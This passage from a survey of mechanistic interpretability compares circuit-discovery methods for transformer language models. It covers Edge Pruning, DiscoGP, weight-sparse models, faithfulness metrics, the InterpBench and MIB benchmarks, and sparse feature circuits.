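Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They searched for one circuit with the model prompted by an instruction, and another with it prompted by three solved examples (few-shot prompting).

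| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within 3 percentage points of the full model in its own setting. The two circuits share 653 edges, while random circuits of the same sizes would share less than one on average. The shared edges alone perform well above chance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The overlap is only partial, since each circuit loses accuracy in the other setting.

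Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a small piece of the circuit. One head attends from "and" or "or" to the operand before it, and a later head attends from the next operand back to the operator. Together the two heads might compute the value of an expression, but the researchers did not test this. A circuit of 1,000 edges is still hard to interpret. Each run used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours.

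### Starting from EAP scores

EAP can shorten Edge Pruning's running time by narrowing the search first, much as Syed and colleagues had proposed for ACDC. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* removes edges with low EAP scores, uses the remaining scores to initialize the masks, and then runs Edge Pruning. At 94% sparsity, this took 1,579 seconds on one H100, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergence was almost the same, at 0.188 compared with 0.190.

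The cut-off has to be lenient. Very sparse circuits found by EAP alone were missing some of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John". The hybrid kept all four heads because it used EAP only to discard the weakest edges and let training choose among the rest. The experiments cover one task in GPT-2 small with an untuned cut-off, so it isn't known whether the saving is as large on a model like CodeLlama, where it would matter most.

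### Masking weights and edges together

An edge mask can disconnect an attention head from the rest of the model, but it can't separate two functions inside the head. DiscoGP, introduced by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, learns a mask for every weight as well as every edge. During training, it rounds each sampled mask to 0 or 1, so the circuit being evaluated has no partially masked weights or edges. It computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened, a trick known as the straight-through estimator.

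DiscoGP replaces removed parts of the model with zeros. Yu and colleagues argue that corrupted activations leave too much information in the model, since a corrupted prompt usually shares most of its words with the clean one. When they ran earlier circuits with zeros in place of everything else, performance fell to near-random levels, which shows how much those circuits relied on the patched values. But the searches that found those circuits used other replacement values, and zeros can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to missing information.

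The training objective has three terms. The first rewards the circuit for giving the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. The second penalises circuit size. The third is a completeness term, which is lowest when the complement (everything outside the circuit) gives each possible answer equal probability. With two possible answers, this term is 0.69 if the complement gives them 50% each and 1.20 if it gives them 90% and 10%.

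The completeness term addresses ACDC's tendency to keep only one of two interchangeable heads. If a DiscoGP circuit did that, the complement would still contain the other head and answer correctly. The term penalizes this, which favors including both heads. The term is easier to satisfy if every route passes through one essential component, such as an early MLP block, because including that component disables the complement whatever else the circuit leaves out.

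Yu and colleagues report that the circuits alone perform nearly perfectly, while the rest of the model without them performs near chance. The selected attention weights were mostly in lower layers and the selected edges mostly in upper ones. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) and *CircuitTree* (2026) later apply DiscoGP to speech. *CircuitTree* combines many yes-or-no circuits into a system that transcribes syllables.

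### Different samples and different replacements

Li and Janson changed how training samples the masks. In their method, uniform gradient sampling, each edge has a parameter θ, the estimated probability that it belongs in the circuit. At each step, the mask takes a random value between 0 and 1 with probability w = θ(1 − θ), is exactly 1 with probability θ − w/2, and is exactly 0 the rest of the time. For θ = 0.9, the edge is partially present 9% of the time, fully present 85.5% of the time and fully removed 5.5% of the time.

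Only the blended samples update the edge's parameter. The slope of the loss, averaged over uniform values between 0 and 1, equals the loss with the edge present minus the loss with it removed, by the same reasoning as integrated gradients. The method therefore estimates the full effect of each edge while most of the other edges are either fully present or fully removed, as they would be in a finished circuit.

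In Li and Janson's tests on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, uniform gradient sampling found better circuits at every size than ACDC, EAP or hard concrete masks on edges, for every replacement value they used. With corrupted prompts, one indirect-object circuit had 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges.

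Li and Janson's other change was optimal ablation, which replaces a removed activation with a trained constant. The best constant depends on what else is removed, so they train the constants and masks together. ACDC and EAP can't do this, because it would mean retraining the constants for every candidate circuit. Mueller and colleagues use a version that takes less compute, in which each component's constant is trained in advance and held fixed during the search.

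At 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than ablation with corrupted prompts, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. The last two differences are partly true by definition, because optimal ablation uses a constant trained to minimize the loss.

Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the one people had found by hand had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other replacement methods, circuits smaller than the hand-found one had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson infer that false information from the removed parts had made the hand-found circuit look much worse than it is. But trained constants also give the search extra freedom. Although a constant can't encode which name is repeated, it can act as a bias that makes up for missing parts in a way the original model never did.

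### Whether the model uses the circuit

Training a mask can find a subnetwork that performs a task even in a network with random weights, so a low loss doesn't prove that the model uses the circuit the mask selects. Edge masks reduce this risk compared with weight masks, because GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges and over 100 million weights. But 32,000 on-or-off choices still give training a lot of freedom to fit the task with a circuit the model doesn't use.

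Bhaskar and colleagues checked this by removing each edge of a circuit, once from the circuit and once from the full model. On all four tasks, edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges had no effect in the model but a small one in the circuit, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. The test covers only edges the search selected, so it can't reveal mechanisms missing from the circuit.

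Bhaskar and colleagues also ran the search from 12 random starting points. Sparsity and KL divergence barely changed between runs, but two circuits typically shared 50–70% of the edges found in either. By the same measure, the two CodeLlama circuits share 35%. Each CodeLlama setting was run only once, so some of the difference between those two circuits may come from the search rather than the prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues did not repeat the reset-network control that Conmy and colleagues had used on subnetwork probing.

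DiscoGP also tests the complement, the model with the circuit removed, to check whether other routes can still perform the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports this test alongside edge overlap. None of these controls directly shows that a component does the same job in the circuit as in the model.

### Training models to be sparse

Edge Pruning uses the same graph as ACDC and EAP. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticises the results of those two earlier methods for stopping at whole heads and MLP blocks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI traced circuits down to single neurons by changing the model itself. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually over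 the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues learn a mask over nodes, which here are single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between the nodes that remain. Mask values are always 0 or 1, and training uses an approximate gradient. The objective combines task loss and circuit size. Hard concrete masks did no better.

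Removed nodes take their mean value over the training data, because patching between matched prompts had missed part of the mechanism. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching does not detect the nodes that carry the name.

Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Counting edges favours sparse models, since in a dense model almost every possible connection between two kept nodes counts as an edge. Some of the circuits are small enough to describe completely, such as the one that closes a string with the matching quotation mark, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later head uses the first neuron's output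 to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over the whole text. A long list should dilute this signal, which led to the prediction that the unpruned model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding parameters while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside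 dense ones, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model changed the dense model's output as expected.

The penalty for making a model interpretable depends on the kind of interpretability. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a layer of labelled concepts to an 8-billion-parameter model and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. That layer shows which concepts contribute to an answer, but the transformer beneath it is still dense.

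### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, this time counted in nodes. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model must continue a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for predicting "he" or "she".

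Matching the model's own output, as Edge Pruning does, would rule out the nonsense task, since the model doesn't behave that way, but a circuit could still match that output using a rule the model doesn't rely on. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with one male and one female name. A circuit can predict the pronoun from the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

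Individual nodes also changed roles. One neuron responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. In another circuit, a head that had attended to the name attended equally to every word, but it still worked because the remaining value nodes responded only to names.

Layer normalisation is part of the problem. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation magnifies what is left, so a few nodes can produce an answer that originally took many. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, and made them generalise better in one model and worse in another.

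Drori mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this pruning method than against sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of pruned circuits, and finds that a much larger share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually than in dense models.

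A researcher replying to Drori proposed a harder test for pruned circuits. An adversary maximizes the loss by choosing which nodes outside the circuit to remove, instead of removing them all. A circuit that works only because the missing parts happen to cancel out would then fail. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

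## How methods have been compared: from known circuits to shared benchmarks

In 2023, researchers compared circuit-discovery methods mainly by how much of a hand-found circuit each one recovered. This was weak evidence because the hand-found circuits had errors and gaps. Hanna and colleagues also showed that a circuit could contain most of the right nodes and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior.

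From 2024, researchers relied more on faithfulness and built known circuits into models. Faithfulness scores also turned out to have problems.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
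- what value to insert
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Its published score was 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, using mean activations and only the token positions that the circuit specifies. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%. They found this worrying because the edge-level test matches the original hypothesis more closely. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Replacing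 means with activations from other prompts also lowered them, though for edges this difference was not statistically significant. Computing the means over more sentences raised the score. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues took the percentages first and got substantially higher scores, with a few individual prompts reaching tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. But scores also varied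 widely within the middle half of the prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

The choice of replacement value can change which circuit is correct. One of the two compiled programs in the ACDC tests computes the fraction of items that are "x", and the model uses one edge only for the items' positions. Replacing that edge's activations with those from another prompt (corrupted activations) leaves the positions unchanged, so the edge seems unnecessary, while replacing them with zeros removes the positions and breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues graded searches that used corrupted activations against an answer key that was right for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the key for corrupted activations, ACDC and edge-level versions of HISP and subnetwork probing all recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. The low scores on those programs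 in 2023 therefore came from the answer key and from scoring nodes, rather than from the search.

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is specified, so a set of edges needs an edge-level test. They think the right replacement value depends on the research question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who asks only how the model picks the name.

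### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87% doesn't show whether 87% is good. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three expectations about circuits into pass-or-fail tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
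- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should have scores that are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To find out how much a useless edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change. An edge in the circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

They applied the tests to six circuits that researchers had used to evaluate ACDC:

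| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: fraction of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: list reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeated sequences) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

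These tests are strict in some ways and lenient in others. A circuit that lowered every logit difference from 4.00 to 3.99 would fail equivalence, because the full model would score higher on every prompt. One unnecessary edge is enough to fail minimality. But a circuit passes equivalence or independence unless the data show a clear violation, so it is easier to pass with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

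Shi and colleagues therefore added two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Removing a published circuit also did more damage than removing random edges from outside it, for all four circuits found in trained models. But on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. When removal means substituting corrupted activations, removing the entire model gives the corrupted run, in which the model has no particular preference. Removing only the circuit can leave parts that push towards the wrong answer, which may explain the greater damage. This did not happen with zero ablation, and they concluded that a circuit cannot be judged by the damage from its removal alone.

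### Training a model to contain a known circuit

Compiled programs have circuits that are known for certain, but most of their weights are zero and they look little like trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary transformers to follow chosen algorithms. The collection has 86 small models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

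The training builds on the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues. Each step of the algorithm is assigned to particular heads or MLP blocks. During training, the program runs the algorithm on one input but swaps in a value from a second input, makes the corresponding swap in the transformer, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. These swaps never touch the components outside the intended circuit. Two of those components could output x and −x, which cancel, and the model would pass every check even though swapping either one alone would change its answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the outside components during training and penalise any effect on the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example.

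Because the circuit is known, matching it is a fair test of a method again. On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing over nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas the 2023 comparison had been ambiguous. EAP did poorly, but EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. With only 16 models, this doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

EAP's poor result may be due more to these models than to EAP itself. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and EAP depends on a single gradient. Each model also runs only one short algorithm, while a language model uses the same heads for thousands of tasks. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since they think a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on large models. The results also gave reason to be cautious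 about zero ablation, which showed effects from components that were supposed to be outside the circuit.

### MIB's tasks and rules

MIB, which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025, went back to ordinary language models and fixed the conditions of the test. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The circuit track has four kinds of task:

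- indirect-object identification
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set

MIB includes a model on a task only if the model is right at least 75% of the time, which leaves 11 combinations if addition and subtraction count as one task. Every prompt has one fixed counterfactual, MIB's term for a corrupted input, so two teams can't get different scores by choosing different corruptions. MIB also has a private test set for each task, and the one for the indirect-object task uses names that appear nowhere in the public data. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), most private sets have around 1,000 prompts, but the multiple-choice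 set has only 50. Small differences in score on that task therefore mean little.

Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, or a score for each edge from which MIB builds the circuits. It measures the faithfulness f of each one, where 0 is the empty circuit and 1 is the full model, and combines them in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1. With k as the share of edges kept,

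CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k runs from 0 to 1. In practice MIB adds up strips. Here is a curve with three points, where each strip runs from the previous size to the current one:

| Edges kept | Width of strip | f | Adds to CPR | Adds to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 1.04 | 0.20 |

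If the middle circuit had matched the model exactly, with f = 1.0, CPR would fall to 0.92 and CMD would improve to 0.08. A high CPR therefore indicates that a circuit does the task well, possibly better than the model, while a low CMD indicates that it behaves like the model.

CPR can exceed 1 because f can exceed 1 when a circuit omits harmful heads. If the model's logit difference is 4 and the empty circuit's is 0, a circuit with a logit difference of 10 has f = 2.5. MIB builds different circuits for the two measures. It ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which puts harmful edges last, and by absolute score for CMD.

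The area gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, but people who study circuits usually want very small ones. A method whose circuits failed completely below 1% of the edges and matched the model at every larger size would have a CMD of just 0.01.

### What MIB found

The tables that Arad and colleagues published include MIB's baseline methods. These are averages over the 11 combinations, together with a separate score for recovering the known circuit in InterpBench, where higher is better:

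| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.72 | not listed | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| EAP-IG, moving inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG on inputs, the version that Hanna and colleagues introduced, did best on both faithfulness measures. Its lead over plain EAP in CMD is tiny and depends on a single combination, Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, where EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. Without that combination, plain EAP would be slightly ahead. EAP-IG on inputs also came last of the three at finding the true circuit in the model where it is known, the one setting where anyone can check.

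Circuits made of whole nodes generally did much worse. On Llama-3.1, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists an average CMD of 0.41 for node scores with integrated gradients, against about 0.10 for EAP-IG on inputs over the same tasks. Part of the difference arises because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size, whether or not the task needs them. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, 1.26% of the total, so a circuit limited to 1% can't include even one. The rule is reasonable, since keeping a node does keep all those connections, but it makes small node circuits almost impossible. Node scores did beat EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 under CPR, which is higher for circuits that perform better.

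The most surprising result was that exact patching of single edges, which EAP and EAP-IG only approximate, did worse than EAP-IG in Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task. Mueller and colleagues reported a CMD of 0.02 for exact patching in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG on inputs scored 0.02. Exact patching also had a higher CPR than EAP-IG in GPT-2 small (2.30 versus 1.85) but a lower one in Qwen-2.5 (1.21 versus 1.63). This is probably because exact patching gives low scores to edges that have backups, so the circuit can leave out both an edge and its backup. That doesn't explain why exact patching does so much worse in Qwen-2.5 than in GPT-2 small, which is known for its backups.

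MIB also shows how much a method gains by searching under the same conditions as the test. All the tests insert counterfactual activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it searched with mean activations (lower is better). A method may therefore score badly on the leaderboard only because it searched under slightly different conditions.

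### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, turned MIB into a competition. The competition, announced in *Shared Task* (2025), had one track for circuits and another for locating single variables in a model's activations. Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track. In MIB's baseline results for the other track, features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts) did no better than the raw coordinates of the activations.

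Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. One entry averaged each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Another used EAP-IG scores to set the starting values of the masks in Edge Pruning, then trained the masks for 1,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. A mask shows how important an edge is but not whether it helps or harms, so they determined the sign afterwards, from either EAP-IG or the gradient of the metric with respect to the mask. A hybrid entry averaged all four sets of scores.

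Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how a circuit is built from them. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, they found that the scores of 9.1% of edges changed sign across ten samples of prompts. They therefore computed scores on ten resampled datasets and dropped any edge whose confidence interval crossed a threshold. With a threshold of zero, an edge with a mean score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would be dropped, because its interval is 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.05/√10, or −0.011 to 0.051. The formula is questionable because the standard deviation across resamples already measures the uncertainty in the score. Dividing it by √10 makes the interval too narrow, and taking more resamples would let more edges through without any new data.

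They also reserved a share of each circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. Suppose a circuit may have only two edges. The edges from A and B to the output score 5 and 4, and the edges from the input to A and B score 1 and 9. Greedy search starts at the output and picks the edge scoring 5, then the one scoring 4. Neither A nor B now has an input, so the clean-up deletes both edges. Integer programming picks the edges scoring 4 and 9, which form a complete path through B.

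The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored entire paths from the embeddings to the output instead of single edges.

All three teams reported results on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, and at least a CPR on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. On the private test set, they scored as follows, with the two indirect-object results first in each cell:

| Method | CMD | CPR |
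|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs (baseline) | 0.02, 0.01, 0.05 | 1.89, 1.73, 1.15 |
| Averaged scores | 0.02, 0.02, 0.07 | 2.11, 1.88, 0.79 |
| Warm-started masks | 0.03, 0.02, 0.07 | 2.37, 1.71, 1.16 |
| Hybrid of the two | 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 | 2.43, 1.88, 1.19 |
| Edge filtering and integer programming | 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 | 1.89, 1.71, 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02, 0.57, not listed | 2.24, 0.35, 0.45 |

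The baseline row comes from Mondorf and colleagues. Arad and colleagues print a weaker baseline, with CMDs of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08, the same figures Mueller and colleagues had published for the public test set. Most entries appear to improve on the weaker baseline's CMD, and Arad and colleagues describe notable gains, but no entry clearly improved on the stronger baseline's CMD. The hybrid raised average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, but most of that gain came from GPT-2 small, where its circuits already favored the right name far more strongly than the model does.

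Nikankin and colleagues compared their methods with greedy search on public test data and found similarly small effects. With integer programming and the reserved share of positive edges, CMD improved in four of six cases, by at most 0.003, and got worse in the other two, by up to 0.010. Integer programming was much better than greedy search at maximising the total score, but this hardly made the circuits more faithful, so they infer that the edge scores are now the weak point.

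The ensembles ran on only 3 of the 11 combinations, and only Nikankin and colleagues reported results for the larger models. Nobody compared running times. Path scoring was excellent in GPT-2 small but almost useless in Qwen-2.5, which is a good reason to test methods on more than one model. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best, because the best method depended on the measure.

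The leaderboard stayed open, and new methods in 2026 still used MIB's data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaced the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with relevance propagation and tested the resulting method on MIB's Llama-3.1 tasks. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR comparable to those of EAP-IG. Its CPR values for EAP-IG on the indirect-object task range from 0.97 to 1.50 across four models, while MIB's range from 1.63 to 3.20, so comparing scores on the same metric between papers still requires care. EAP-IG remains the usual starting point, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends it as the default.

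### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Shared rules make scores comparable, but the score itself may still be the wrong one to use. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing on four language tasks. For each pair, they checked which circuit had the lower KL divergence on one set of prompts and which more often gave the model's own answer on another set. On Greater-Than, any correct year counted. The two measures ranked the circuits differently in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

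Some disagreement is inevitable because KL divergence compares whole distributions, so a circuit can be close to the model on average and still flip a few answers that were nearly tied. Each set also had only 100 prompts. Geng and colleagues made their own pairs by swapping components in and out of published circuits. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the average loss from picking the worse circuit was between 1 and 4 percentage points. The results were much worse when the replacement values were zeros. On Greater-Than, the score then chose the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, and the average loss was over 25 points.

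They attribute the problem to the partly replaced inputs that a circuit's components receive. A circuit can score well because it works well on these inputs. To test this, they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, which reversed 96 of them. This is good evidence that replacement values contribute to the problem, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to the real mechanism, because their second measure also runs the circuit with replaced activations.

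### How far the dataset defines the circuit

All of these comparisons take the task as given. A researcher collects prompts, and the method averages its edge scores over them to produce one circuit, whether or not the model handles all the prompts in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested what happens when the model handles them in different ways.

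They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B with an equal mix of two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and kept 5% of the edges. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

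Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as the specialised ones. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The method had therefore combined two mechanisms in one circuit, and the faithfulness score did not show this. A circuit of this size has plenty of room for both, because 5% of the model's roughly one million edges is about 50,000.

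The same thing can happen within what a person would call one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentence or changing its syntax. They then tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other variant's prompts, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

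One-way transfer is ambiguous because the harder variant may need everything the easier one needs and more. Only the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. By contrast, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses EAP to find a circuit for each example and reports that circuits within a task share many components, which the model needs for that task. Both findings can be true if variants share a core set of components and differ in the rest.

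Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. Their method computes edge scores for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each cluster. On a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, it produced seven clusters, none of which mixed the two tasks. It was less reliable within a single task. It separated the variants in all seven of the strongest cases, but the circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four of them, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The clusters also depend on EAP-IG scores, so errors in those scores carry over to the clusters.

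A faithful circuit may therefore be one mechanism, several, or part of one that is enough for the chosen prompts. Even when it is a single mechanism, people can't learn its algorithm from the faithfulness score. A circuit of 50,000 edges can have a faithfulness of 1 while nobody knows what any of its heads compute. MIB's circuit track ranks methods for locating circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that explaining them still largely requires people, and introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt the explanation. The benchmark uses the InterpBench models because the role of each of their components is already known.

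## Tracing features and replacement models instead of heads

A circuit of heads and MLP blocks can be faithful and still explain little, because each component performs many functions. An MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and a graph that treats the whole block as one node doesn't show which of its computations the model uses for the task. From 2024, researchers increasingly searched for circuits of features, which are directions in activation space each meant to represent one concept.

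Single neurons are an obvious smaller unit than heads, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. For example, a vector of two numbers can hold three concepts along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the vector is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, their dot products are each about 1 instead of 2, so the scheme works well only when few concepts are active at once.

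A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector x from a few entries in a large dictionary:

x = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + … + b + error

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active it is on this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so most f_i are zero on any given input.

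### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each feature at each token position as a node. The autoencoders failed to reproduce 1–15% of the variance in the activations, so the errors became nodes too. Together, the features and errors add up to the original activation.

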